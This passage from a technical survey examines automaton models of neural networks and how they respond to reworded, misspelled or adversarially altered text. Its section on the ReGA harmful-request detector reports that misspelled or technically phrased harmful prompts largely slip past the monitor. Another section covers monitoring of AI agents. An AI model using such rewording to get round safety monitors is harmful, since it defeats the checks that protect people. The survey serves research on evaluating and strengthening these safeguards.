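Perplexity, one of the recommended measures, had a correlation of 0.90 with the AUC for Llama 2 on both kinds of altered text. Song and colleagues conclude that chains detect altered text better when they imitate the language model well. But they calculate this measure as the difference in perplexity between normal and abnormal text, so it already reflects how well the chain separates the two groups. A high correlation with the AUC is therefore unsurprising.

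### When a paraphrase counts as abnormal

In both tests, the chain is supposed to flag every altered sentence, even if the meaning is the same. But if a sentence praises a film in both modern and Shakespearean English, an automaton that explains the sentiment verdict should reach equivalent states for the two versions. A chain that treated the versions alike throughout would have an AUC of 0.5, which would count as a failure.

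A chain that reacts to style isn't necessarily wrong, because which openings belong in the same state depends on what the automaton is meant to explain. A language model should predict different next words after "thou art" than after "you are", so it makes sense to separate the two openings in a state model of next-word prediction. In a state model of the sentiment verdict, it makes sense to separate them only if the language model's verdict depends on the style.

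Song and colleagues put all the altered sentences in one group, whether or not the language model's answer changed, and report only how well the chain separates them from the originals. In their Shakespearean example, they write that the sentiment changes with the style, but don't make clear whether they mean the sentence's actual sentiment or the sentiment the model assigned to it.

Results for GPT-4 suggest that only some of the altered sentences mislead the model. When *DecodingTrust* tested it on sentences altered to fool Alpaca, GPT-4 judged the sentiment correctly in 77% of cases. It was right in only 23% when deciding whether two questions were duplicates, but some of these errors may not be real, because changing one word can make two equivalent questions different. If Alpaca and Llama 2 behave similarly, a monitor that flags every attacked sentence will flag many that the model handles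 correctly.

A low AUC is also hard to interpret. Alpaca's mean of 0.55 on restyled text could mean that the abstract states mostly ignore style, or that the restyled sentences pass through different states with equally common transitions, like the traces A, A, A, B and C, C, C, D. Comparing each original's states with those of its restyled versions, as Du and colleagues did for speech recordings, would show which explanation is right.

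### False answers and unusual phrases

For every task, the five best settings used plain Markov chains. Song and colleagues suspect that HMMs did worse because they add a second layer of abstraction. But Zhu, Chen and colleagues (*PoLLMgraph*, 2024) found that HMMs did better when they used similar state models to detect false answers. Their Markov version learns one set of transition probabilities from true answers and another from false ones, then checks which set makes a new trace more likely. Their HMM version learns how often each unseen state occurs in true and in false answers.

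On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the Markov version had an AUC of 0.73 and the HMM had 0.88 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both used a Gaussian mixture to form the abstract states. The two studies used different models and different scoring methods, so neither ranking is likely to hold for language models in general.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the detectors on a different set of questions, HaluEval, and tested them on TruthfulQA. The HMM's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.74 and the Markov version's from 0.73 to 0.71, so the HMM lost most of its advantage. Because these tests changed the questions, they don't show what happens when the same question or answer is reworded.

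In their examples, Zhu and colleagues noticed that unusual word combinations, such as "eating watermelon seeds", tended to make the detector classify true answers as false. An unusual paraphrase of a true answer might have the same effect, but they did not test this.

### Harmful requests in other words

*ReGA*, the detector of harmful text by Wei and colleagues, has the opposite goal from the style test because its classification should stay the same when the wording changes. A harmful request remains harmful if someone misspells it or rewrites it in technical language. The Markov chain's 32 states often failed to reflect this. The detector caught 87% of plainly worded harmful texts from other collections, but on average only 40% of the misspelled requests and 40% of the technical ones.

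The drop from 87% overstates the effect of the rewording, because Wei and colleagues made the altered requests with SORRY-Bench, whose plain requests are already harder to detect. The chain caught between 36% and 76% of those plain requests, depending on the category. The simple average of the four categories is 58%, so the rewording may have lowered detection by closer to 20 percentage points than to 50. This is a rough estimate, because the categories may differ in size.

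The effect also depended on the language model that supplied the internal vectors:

| Language model | Misspelled requests caught | Technical requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51% | 59% |
| Llama 2 | 47% | 50% |
| Qwen | 68% | 39% |
| Mistral | 49% | 52% |
| Koala | 9% | 13% |
| Baichuan | 15% | 26% |

Misspellings were a greater obstacle than technical language for five of the six models, but the opposite was true for Qwen. A single robustness figure for the method would not show this difference.

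A chain can have low accuracy and still have high fidelity to the language model. If the model also fails to recognise a misspelled request as harmful, a chain that misses it may be describing the model correctly. Wei and colleagues do not compare the chain's classifications with the models' refusals of these requests, so their results don't establish whether the chain stopped matching the model or reproduced its mistakes.

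*ReGA* includes an example in which a chain still classifies a text as safe despite an odd phrase. The harmless question "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" includes two transitions with probabilities of only 1% and 2%, so a score based on transitions alone, like the one Song and colleagues use for altered text, would be low. *ReGA* also takes into account that the visited states are common among safe texts, which brings the total to 6.0, above the safety threshold of 5.34.

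Wei and colleagues compared their detector, *ReGA*, with a general-purpose chain in the style of *LUNA*. On plainly worded harmful prompts from HarmBench, *ReGA* caught 81% and the general chain caught 21%. *ReGA* applies PCA to a small set of safe and harmful texts, so the directions it keeps are more likely to concern safety. Choosing directions for a particular question evidently helps, but the results on misspelled requests show that the states still depend on wording.

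### Chains of reasoning steps and actions

Some newer chains describe units larger than tokens, which leaves out much of the wording. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the internal states of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models at each step of their written reasoning and counts the transitions between clusters. The reasoning tends to start in clusters that set up the problem and end in clusters that combine results.

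*PRISM* (2026) uses four main categories of reasoning step: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, and final answer. Another language model assigns each step to a category. The simplest chain over these categories has 16 transition probabilities, so a person can easily read them all.

A synonym changes such a trace only if it changes the category of a step or the course of the reasoning, so the trace should be more stable than one based on every token's vector. But this stability comes partly from discarding information. Two wordings of a mathematics question could produce the same sequence of categories but different final answers, and the chain would not show the difference.

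*ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors AI agents, uses states that are further removed from the text. Each state combines yes-or-no facts about an agent's surroundings that experts consider relevant to safety. In one example, the chain tracks an agent's interactions with a stove, and one of its states is unsafe. Rewording the agent's instructions affects this chain only if the agent then acts differently. The chain could help people predict dangerous actions, but it can't explain why one wording leads to a dangerous action and another doesn't.

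## Networks built as automata

All the automata described so far are separate from the network they describe, so the two can stop matching when the wording changes. Some researchers avoid this problem by building the automaton into the network. If the automaton computes the answer, its fidelity is 100% on every input, including paraphrases and misspellings. But the answer can still be wrong. The remaining questions are whether the automaton still gives the right answer when the wording changes, and whether people can still read it after training.

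### From an expression to a network

A regular expression compactly describes a set of word sequences, and every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton. In *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) convert hand-written regular expressions into a "finite-automaton recurrent neural network" (FA-RNN), which can then learn from data.

One of their expressions picks out questions about distance from a collection of airline queries called ATIS. With ANY for their wildcard symbol, it is

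`ANY* (how (far | long) | distance) ANY*`

The asterisk means "any number of times" and the vertical bar means "or". The expression matches every sentence that contains "how far", "how long" or "distance".

The equivalent automaton has three states. It starts in s₀, moves to s₁ on "how", and moves from s₁ to the accepting state s₂ on "far" or "long". The word "distance" leads straight from s₀ to s₂. Any word at all can also leave the automaton in s₀ or s₂, so it may follow several paths at once. As a WFA, it has a matrix of zeros and ones for each word, and its score for a sentence is the number of paths that end in s₂. Here are the path counts for "how far is Oakland":

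| After reading | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| how | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| far | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| is | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oakland | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score is 1, so the sentence matches.

Multiplying the row of counts by the next word's matrix is already the computation of a simple recurrent network. The matrices for all the words form a transition tensor T, a three-dimensional table in which T[w, i, j] is entry i, j of the matrix for word w. The 27 expressions for the airline queries have 107 states altogether, which makes 11,449 entries per word. Jiang and colleagues reduce this by splitting the tensor into three smaller tables:

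T[w, i, j] ≈ Σₖ V[w, k] · D₁[i, k] · D₂[j, k].

The sum has 150 or 200 terms, so each word needs only that many numbers of its own. For automata with 100 states, 100 terms were enough to keep the error to 1% or less.

A final layer combines the matches into a label. Its rules can be logical, such as "choose this label if the first or second expression matches and the third doesn't". The network replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, so it can also handle partial matches.

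### One synonym for "far"

Suppose somebody asks "how distant is Oakland". After "how", the path counts are 1, 1 and 0, as before. But "distant" is not in the expression, so the path through s₁ ends there, and the sentence scores 0.

The FA-RNN can recover the match with the help of GloVe embeddings. Each word has a row v of numbers from the table V, which reflects only the expressions. A further matrix G converts the word's GloVe embedding u into numbers of the same kind, and the network uses a mixture of the two:

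z = β · v + (1 − β) · uG.

If β is 1, the network uses only the expressions. Suppose instead that β is 0.5 and the GloVe part gives "distant" a weight of 0.6 for moving from s₁ to s₂. The expression part gives it 0, so the mixed weight is 0.3. The sentence now scores 0.3, which may be enough for the right label if no other expression matches better.

But the GloVe part also gives a weight to every other word that has an embedding. If "much" gets 0.4, its mixed weight is 0.2, and "how much is the flight" becomes a weak match for distance. Exactly two words lead from s₁ to s₂ in the original automaton, but every word does to some degree in the mixed one, so a reader can no longer list the phrases that count as a match.

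Jiang and colleagues found that the embeddings did not help before training. They suggest that words with similar embeddings may not be interchangeable for a particular task, and that training adjusts G accordingly. In the airline queries, for example, "flight" and "plane" are close in meaning but point to different labels. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) found that changing "flights" to "planes" made a trained neural model switch from the flight label to the aircraft label, even where the two words meant the same thing. Synonyms lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the label by 19.8% on these queries, and paraphrases lowered it by 18.6%. The effect was negligible on the SNIPS queries. The model in that study was not an FA-RNN, and Jiang and colleagues did not test theirs on reworded queries.

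### Accuracy with and without training

Jiang and colleagues tested the FA-RNN on the airline queries, on general questions sorted into six categories, and on text messages that were either spam or not. They compared it with several other networks, including a GRU that reads each sentence in both directions.

| Classifier | Training data used | Airline queries | Questions | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
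| Original expressions | none | 87.0% | 64.4% | 93.2% |
| FA-RNN | none | 86.5% | 62.0% | 93.0% |
| FA-RNN | 1% | 90.4% | 67.8% | 93.1% |
| FA-RNN | 10% | 90.8% | 79.6% | 96.8% |
| FA-RNN | all | 96.5% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Two-way GRU | 1% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Two-way GRU | all | 96.8% | 91.5% | 98.4% |

Without training, the FA-RNN is almost as accurate as the expressions it came from. The small drop in accuracy comes from the approximate tensor and the embeddings. Trained on 1% of the airline data, or about 40 queries, it is almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the GRU. Trained on all the data, the two are about equally accurate.

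In the spam tests, training made up for gaps in the expressions. The original expressions were usually right when they flagged a message, but they missed a fair amount of spam. Training on 3% of the data greatly increased the share of spam the network caught, with only a moderate rise in false alarms. The tests used ordinary messages, none of which was a deliberate rewording of another.

### Converting the network back

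The trained FA-RNN is still a WFA. Multiplying out the smaller tables gives the exact matrix for every word, so the WFA's path scores match the network's on any sentence. But for the airline queries, each matrix has at least 11,449 entries, and most of them can be fractions after training.

Jiang and colleagues recover readable expressions by replacing every weight with 1 if it reaches a threshold and with 0 otherwise. They also round the weights of the last layer. In the distance example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the transition for "distant", so the recovered expression would miss the synonym even though the network recognises it. A threshold of 0.15 would keep "distant" but also turn "how much" into a full match.

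The recovered expressions were 87.5% accurate on the airline queries and 73.6% on the questions, better than the original expressions on both. On the text messages, they were 1.2 points less accurate than the originals. They were also less accurate than the fully trained network, by about 9 points on the airline queries, 18 on the questions and 7 on the text messages.

These losses limit the fidelity of the recovered expressions. The network is right on 91.3% of the questions and the expressions on 73.6%, so they must disagree on at least 17.7%. Even on the original wording, then, fidelity is at most about 82% for questions, 91% for airline queries and 93% for text messages. Jiang and colleagues do not report the actual figures. Fidelity may well be lower on reworded sentences, because the threshold removes small weights, and a synonym that the network recognises only through its embedding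 is likely to have a small weight.

Some of the recovered rules are still informative. For example, the expression for questions about aircraft gained the words "jet" and "737". It also gained transitions that 787 or 796 different words can trigger, which are more specific than a wildcard but hardly easier to understand. The recovered expressions are easier to read than the WFA, which is unreadable, but they lose its exactness.

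### Patterns that allow for other words

In *SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018), the network learns its own patterns. The classifier contains 30 to 70 small automata, each with two to seven states in a row. In each state, an automaton can read a word and move forward, read a word and stay where it is (which allows for an extra word), or move forward without reading anything (which allows for a missing word).

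Each automaton finds its best match anywhere in the text, and a small ordinary neural network turns the match scores into a label. Only the patterns have finite states, so no automaton explains the final decision.

The weight for moving forward on a word with embedding v is

σ(w · v + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are learned separately for each state. If w is large and points towards the embedding of one word, and b is strongly negative, the pattern accepts little besides that word. If w is close to zero and b is large, it accepts any word. Most learned patterns are somewhere in between. One of them matches "mesmerizing portrait of a", "engrossing portrait of a" and "fascinating portrait of a", so it can accept many synonyms without listing them.

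Another pattern matches "funniest and most likeable book" by staying in the same state while reading "most". Suppose each of the other four words has weight 0.9 and staying has weight 0.6. Without "most", the match would score 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. With it, the score is 0.66 × 0.6 ≈ 0.39. The extra word weakens this match but would stop an exact pattern from matching.

Schwartz and colleagues compared SoPa with a classifier based on fixed words and wildcards, and with an LSTM that reads in both directions:

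| Task | Fixed patterns | Two-way LSTM | SoPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 75.5% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 88.5% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Story endings, right or wrong | 62.2% | 65.2% | 66.5% |

SoPa beat fixed patterns by ten points on film reviews, but it also uses pretrained embeddings and a more flexible final classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much soft matching helps with varied wording. Allowing for extra and missing words seems to have contributed little. In a slightly different version of SoPa, removing both options changed the accuracy on film reviews from 84.8% to 85.0%. These options might matter more on reworded text, but Schwartz and colleagues did not test SoPa on altered reviews or on texts longer than those in training.

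### Networks with a fixed set of states

In the networks of Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, the states belong to the recurrent network itself. After each word, the network computes a vector u as usual and compares it with a fixed number of learned vectors s₁, s₂ and so on, called centroids. The probability of moving to centroid i is

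αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ).

The "temperature" τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the centroid with the largest dot product. If there are two centroids, with u · s₁ = 2 and u · s₂ = 1, the first has a probability of 73% when τ is 1 and more than 99.99% when τ is 0.1. The network then either picks one centroid as its next state or uses the average of all of them, weighted by their probabilities.

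Wang and colleagues prove that a network that picks one centroid at random, according to these probabilities, moves between its states exactly as a probabilistic automaton does. As τ approaches zero, the network behaves like a DFA. The proof requires that the network carry nothing else from word to word. This is true of a GRU but not of an LSTM, which also has a memory vector called the cell state.

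For five small artificial languages, Wang and colleagues trained GRU networks with 50 centroids and extracted the smallest correct DFA every time. For film reviews from IMDB, however, they used LSTM networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The last three networks in this table have extra connections from the cell state:

| Network | How it sets the next state | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | no centroids | 10.1% |
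| LSTM with 10 centroids | average | 9.4% |
| With extra connections, 10 centroids | average | 9.2% |
| With extra connections, 10 centroids | one centroid, chosen directly | 11.1% |
| With extra connections, 10 centroids | one centroid, chosen with random noise | 11.0% |

The networks that averaged the centroids made fewer errors than the ordinary LSTM, but averaging allows infinitely many states. The two networks that came closer to choosing a single centroid made more errors.

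The centroids are only partly readable. In a version with five centroids, the words that led most strongly to the negative state were "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", and those for the positive state were "loved", "definitely", "8" and "realistic". The "8" presumably comes from ratings out of ten, so "eight" might not have the same effect. Another state's top words were "not", "or", "italian" and "never", which have no clear shared meaning.

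Wang and colleagues tested their networks on longer and more complex inputs than those in training, but only in artificial languages. They trained networks on parentheses nested up to five deep, then tested them on strings nested 20 deep and up to 1,000 symbols long. The best network with centroids had an error rate of 2%, compared with 54% for the ordinary LSTM. With a much smaller training set, the rates were 38% and 52%. In an example they examined closely, the network stored the nesting depth in its cell state and used just two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject", so the success on longer strings depended on memory outside the finite states.

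*Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs* (2020), by the same researchers, trained a finite-state network on IMDB reviews and tested whether its uncertainty could be used to detect reviews from a different collection. The network was one of the two best methods compared. But the reviews in the other collection had different authors and subjects, so the results don't show how the network responds when someone rewords a review it already classifies correctly.

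In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco also train a network that can be read as a DFA. They report that it handles noise better than methods that search for a DFA directly. They tested on artificial languages too.

### Discrete codes in a transformer

A transformer uses many vectors at once, so a single set of centroids is not enough. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, add a codebook, a library of learned vectors called codes, at many points in the network. At each point, the program replaces the transformer's vector with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. The researchers then train the network further to work with this restriction.

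They first tried it on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Each state appears as a two-digit number and has ten equally likely successors. The table shows how often the transformer's own sequences followed the machine's rules:

| Location of the codebooks | Codes active at each point | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 1 | 63.7% |
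| Attention and feed-forward layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues most closely studied the strictest version, shown in the third row. It had codes that corresponded to individual states of the machine with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When the researchers replaced one state's codes with another's, the network's predictions shifted towards those for the other state. This is direct evidence that the codes function as states, and most extracted automata lack such evidence. But more than a third of the network's moves were invalid.

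On text, the restriction also made the model less accurate. A transformer with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time without the restriction and 46.7% of the time with eight active codes in each part of its attention. The restricted model was about as accurate as an unrestricted model with 160 million parameters.

The codes don't turn the transformer into a readable automaton. One of the settings for the artificial machine uses four active codes from a codebook of 2,000, which gives about 660 billion possible combinations at a single point. Attention also lets the network use the codes of all earlier tokens, so the current codes alone don't determine what comes next.

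Many codes have a recognisable meaning, such as months of the year, football or fighting. Tamkin and colleagues checked some of the simplest against regular expressions, such as one that matches years beginning with 2. The codes fitted these expressions much better than single neurons did. This test can show that a code responds to a particular spelling, but not that it responds to the same idea in other words. The code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it. The researchers suspect that the network stores information in nearby tokens and retrieves it later. A paraphrase could therefore change where or whether the code is active, but they did not test this.

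### Regular expressions against a language model

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) tests fixed patterns on altered sentences. Its system answers questions about an image classifier, such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall, by using a language model to translate each question into a database query. The researchers compared Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters that they fine-tuned for this task, with a set of regular expressions.

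On 500 questions in their original wording, the expressions produced the right result 74.4% of the time and Gemma 95.2%. Vasu and Mangannavar then altered the questions in seven ways, though not every change could be made to every question:

| Change | Questions | Regular expressions | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 275 | 48.7% | 79.6% |
| Synonyms | 150 | 72.0% | 89.3% |
| Extra words | 500 | 80.8% | 86.6% |
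| Telegraphic style | 450 | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| Swapped words | 384 | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Missing words | 303 | 39.9% | 42.6% |
| Grammatical errors | 140 | 84.3% | 67.9% |

The gap is largest for typos. An expression written to match "kitchen" can't match "kitchn", but a language model can often recover the intended word.

Gemma was more accurate than the expressions when words were replaced with synonyms, but it is unclear whether the synonyms affected it less. Vasu and Mangannavar report that Gemma kept 100% of its original accuracy and the expressions kept 89%. These percentages imply original accuracies of about 89% for Gemma and 81% for the expressions, but the paper elsewhere reports 95.2% and 74.4%. If the reported accuracies are right, Gemma lost about six percentage points with synonyms and the expressions lost only about two. With typos, the expressions lost more whichever original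 accuracies are used.

Gemma also had an advantage because its 50,000 training questions included synonyms such as "proportion" for "percentage". It correctly answered only 45.1% of 182 questions with less familiar phrasing, and only 12% of informal questions, such as ones beginning "yo how many". Vasu and Mangannavar give no results for the expressions on these questions.

The expressions did better than Gemma on questions with grammatical errors. Vasu and Mangannavar call this "deafness to syntax" and argue that it isn't real robustness, because a pattern that ignores sentence structure can't be affected by changes to it. For example, "Which objects appear in bedrooms but not kitchens?" and "Which objects appear in kitchens but not bedrooms?" contain the same words but mean different things. A system that ignored word order would give the same answer to both, and would usually be wrong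 on at least one. The seven alterations test only whether a system keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same. To show understanding, it must also change its answer when the meaning changes.

The expressions depend partly on word order. Some require certain words to be next to each other, and swapping words lowered the expressions' accuracy to 67.2%. Comparisons on changes of sentence structure have some value, although Vasu and Mangannavar consider them uninformative. Somebody who types an ungrammatical question still wants the right answer, and the expressions gave it more often.

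The airline expression for distance has a similar weakness. It matches "how far is Oakland" but also "how long is the flight to Oakland", which is a question about time. Anyone who reads the expression can predict this mistake, because the expression contains "how long".

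## Testing a model on every edited form of a text

The typos in Vasu and Mangannavar's questions were only a sample of the mistakes people might make. A finite automaton can describe every version of a text that small spelling changes can produce, and a program can then search or sample those versions. Such an automaton describes the variation in the text, not the language model.

### 230 ways to write "good"

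The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. An automaton for all strings within one edit of "good" needs ten states. Each state records how far the automaton has got through "good", from 0 to 4 letters, and whether it has used its one edit. Until then, it has four options at every point:

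- read the next letter of "good" and move forward
- read a different letter and move forward (a substitution)
- read an extra letter and stay in place (an insertion)
- move forward without reading anything (a deletion)

Each of the last three uses the one allowed edit, after which only the first option remains. The automaton accepts a string if at least one path reaches the end of "good" just as the string ends. For example, it accepts "god" by skipping one "o" but rejects "gud", which needs two edits, a substitution and a deletion.

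With 26 letters, the automaton accepts 230 strings:

| Change | Strings | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | "good" itself |
| Substitution | 100 | 4 positions × 25 other letters |
| Deletion | 3 | "ood", "god" and "goo" |
| Insertion | 126 | 5 places × 26 letters, minus 4 duplicates |

The automaton stays small for longer texts. "The film is good" has 16 characters, so an automaton needs only 34 states to accept every version with at most one edit. There are 875 such versions if we ignore capitals and allow only letters and spaces. With at most two edits, there are more than 300,000, and 51 states are enough.

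The set is exact, but it is based on spelling rather than meaning. It contains "food", "gold" and "god", which mean something different from "good", and leaves out "great", which is close in meaning but four edits away. Even the common typing error "godo" is two edits away. No known automaton accepts exactly the paraphrases of a given sentence. People can write synonyms into a regular expression, such as `(good|great|fine)`, but it then covers only the words they thought of.

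### From letters to tokens

In *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022) present a program that tests a language model on every string that matches a regular expression. They used GPT-2 models from 2019, mainly the largest, GPT-2 XL.

ReLM first turns the expression into an automaton that reads characters. But GPT-2 reads tokens, and it can represent "The" as one token or as T-he, Th-e or T-h-e. Wherever a path through the automaton spells out a token, ReLM adds a shortcut for that token from the start of the path to its end. The new automaton accepts every tokenization of every matching string.

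A tokenizer always produces the same tokenization for a given text, usually the shortest, and ReLM can also restrict the automaton to that one. But GPT-2 sometimes generates a different one. This happened in about 3% of the texts that the small GPT-2 generated without a prompt, and 2% of those from GPT-2 XL.

ReLM can list the matching strings in order of probability or draw them at random. When the set includes edited strings, choosing each letter evenly from the alphabet puts too many edits near the start. A program that chose the first letter of an edited "good" this way would use up the edit on that letter 96% of the time, although only 51 of the 230 strings (22%) start with a letter other than "g". In a test with an opening of about 20 characters, Kuchnik and colleagues found that this kind of sampling put 80% of the edits in the first six characters. They corrected the bias by weighting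 each transition by the number of strings that can follow it.

### A bias that changes direction

One test used the pattern "The man (or woman) was trained in", followed by one of ten subjects. Kuchnik and colleagues drew 5,000 samples for each gender and calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the model treated men and women alike.

| Strings allowed | p-value | Subjects in the samples |
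|---|---|---|
| Usual tokenization, no edits | 10⁻²²⁹ | Medicine, social sciences and art leaned towards women; engineering and computing subjects towards men |
| Usual tokenization, up to one edit | 10⁻⁵⁴ | More even, with a peak at art; art and business leaned the opposite way from before |
| Any tokenization, with the model also generating the opening | 10⁻¹⁸ | Mostly art for both genders |

A p-value of 10⁻¹⁸ still leaves no real doubt that GPT-2 XL treats the genders differently, so the edits and tokenizations did not remove the bias. They did change its direction in art, so an automaton that described the model perfectly on the unedited sentences would get that direction wrong on the edited ones.

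The last row differs from the first in both tokenization and how the opening was produced. Kuchnik and colleagues also tried a fixed opening with any tokenization, and again the differences shrank and art became common. They found that the model was ten times as likely to produce one unusual tokenization of "trained" as the usual one, though the two look the same to a reader, and that the unusual one led to endings such as "artificial".

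The edits are a less precise test of harmless variation because some of them change the meaning. One edit can turn "trained" into "rained", and Kuchnik and colleagues do not separate such edits from those that preserve the meaning.

### Insults and web addresses

To test for toxic language, Kuchnik and colleagues searched a large text file for six insults and found 2,807 matches. They gave GPT-2 XL the part of each sentence before the insult and checked whether it could produce the insult using only its 40 most likely tokens at each step. With the original spelling and usual tokenization, it could do so for 27% of the prompts they compared. When they allowed one edit and any tokenization, the figure rose to 91%. They report a 2.5-fold gain, which matches the ratio of 91% to the 37% they measured on the full set of prompts. On the prompts they compared, the gain is about 3.4-fold.

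Allowing more strings can only increase the number of successes, so a rise by itself doesn't show that the model is unstable. Some successes were also false. In "She's a witch", for example, the edit had turned an insult into an ordinary word.

In a harder version, the model had to produce the whole sentence without a prompt. The search found 6,616 token sequences, 93 times as many as with the original spelling and usual tokenization. Two of the 2,807 sentences together accounted for over a quarter of these, with more than 900 each.

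In the memorization test, ReLM searched for real web addresses that GPT-2 XL could reproduce and found them 15 times faster than random generation did. Kuchnik and colleagues suggest also searching for near-copies, because models can memorize text imperfectly. They report no run of this test with edits, so it provides no evidence about how spelling affects memorization.

ReLM measures only the language model's behaviour, so none of these results is a measure of fidelity.

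### Searching for mistakes with a rough automaton

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine an automaton for the allowed strings with one learned from the network. The user writes a rule as a DFA, for example that every opening tag in a document must have a closing tag later on. The program then works in a loop:

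1. L*, the query-learning algorithm, proposes a DFA for the network.
2. The program checks whether this DFA accepts any string that the rule forbids. For two DFAs, it can settle this exactly.
3. If there is such a string, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the program reports a mistake and stops. Otherwise the proposed DFA was wrong, and L* revises it.
4. If the DFA obeys the rule, the program samples strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. If it finds one, L* revises the DFA. If not, the program reports that the network obeys the rule.

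Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried this on 30 networks trained on random languages with five letters, using 138 rules. The program found mistakes in 109 cases and took 21 seconds on average. Extracting a DFA first and checking it afterwards found mistakes in only 30 cases and took 444 seconds. Random testing found mistakes in 122 cases but took 92 seconds. Its examples averaged 111 letters, compared with 11 for the program's.

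The DFA can also show that a mistake belongs to a pattern. One network wrongly accepted "abcee", and in the DFA the letters "abce" formed a loop. The network also accepted the string with "abce" repeated any number of times up to 100. The program found patterns like this for 81 of the 109 mistakes.

But an automaton can be useful for finding mistakes without being a good explanation. Seven networks recognised chains of contact between people with an average accuracy of 99%, and a two-state DFA was enough to find a mistake in each. The method that extracts a DFA first produced automata with 124 states on average, so two states are unlikely to describe these networks well.

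### What a 1% guarantee covers

A mistake that the program reports is certain, because it has run the network on that string. A report that the network obeys the rule is only statistical. It means that, with probability at least 1 − γ, a random string has a chance of less than ε of being one that the network wrongly accepts. (*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a method with the same asymmetry.)

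In the robustness tests, both ε and γ were 1%. By the formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use, the first round of sampling then needs

(1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + ln 2) ≈ 530 strings.

If 1% of random strings exposed a mistake, the chance of missing all of them in 530 draws would be 0.99⁵³⁰, or about 0.5%.

The guarantee depends on how the random strings are chosen. By default, the program picks each letter with equal probability and has a fixed chance of stopping after each one. For English, almost all such strings are gibberish.

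To certify robustness, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use an edit automaton to require that the network give the same answer on every string within, say, one edit of the original. Their definition limits the probability of an error among all random strings, including those outside the edit set. With 26 equally likely letters, the 230 strings within one edit of "good" have a total probability below 0.004%, whatever the chance of stopping when generating a random string, so a classifier could get them all wrong and still meet a 1% limit.

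Sampling only from the edited versions gives a much more useful guarantee. If all 230 were equally likely, a 1% limit would allow at most two errors. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their method with two others that did sample this way, but they don't make clear whether their own did. For a set as small as 230, running the network on every string is simpler.

The certification tests used two simple artificial languages, a communication protocol and a model of an online shop. Each string could have up to five changes that left the correct answer the same, such as inserting a dummy symbol that the correct automaton ignores. Every network was 100% accurate and every method certified it, so the tests don't show whether certification would catch a network that fails on altered strings.

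The choice of samples also affected how many mistakes the program found. In an extended version of the work, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three ways of choosing strings for the 138 rules:

| Source of the test strings | Rules with a mistake found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94 | 89 seconds |
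| The proposed DFA | 109 | 38 seconds |
| A search guided by the network's scores | 30 | 177 seconds |

Each run had a limit of 300 seconds, so some of the missed mistakes may be due to timeouts and not to false assurances.

None of these tests used natural text. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that a more powerful kind of grammar may suit natural language better, and that very large alphabets may need register automata, which can store and compare values. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (2025) extracts such automata from networks that read numbers, such as past prices. The method looks for automata whose classification stays the same when the input changes slightly. This avoids brittle explanations, but it makes the automaton less faithful to the network if the network itself is brittle.

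Other methods aim to prove that the network's answer stays the same. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021) covers changes that the user programs, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* covers edits to the input of convolutional text classifiers, which are not recurrent. Such a proof could also help establish a DFA's fidelity to the network, because a program can check exactly whether the DFA gives the same answer for every string that an edit automaton accepts. If the DFA and the network give the same answer for "good", and neither changes its answer on any of the other 229 strings, their fidelity on the whole set is 100%.

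### Automata learned from constrained GPT-2

Automata can also restrict what a language model writes. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) combine GPT-2 with a "guide" automaton that permits only certain symbols at each step. They then learn a probabilistic automaton that describes the combination, in which each state has only one next state for each symbol.

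As in the version of L* for next-symbol probabilities, openings with similar predictions share a state, but the comparison ignores continuations that the guide forbids. Skipping them made the new algorithm about 24 times as fast as the standard one on random automata of about 1,000 states. However, the resulting automaton contains no information about forbidden wordings. If the guide permits only "was trained in", the automaton can't predict what GPT-2 would write after "studied".

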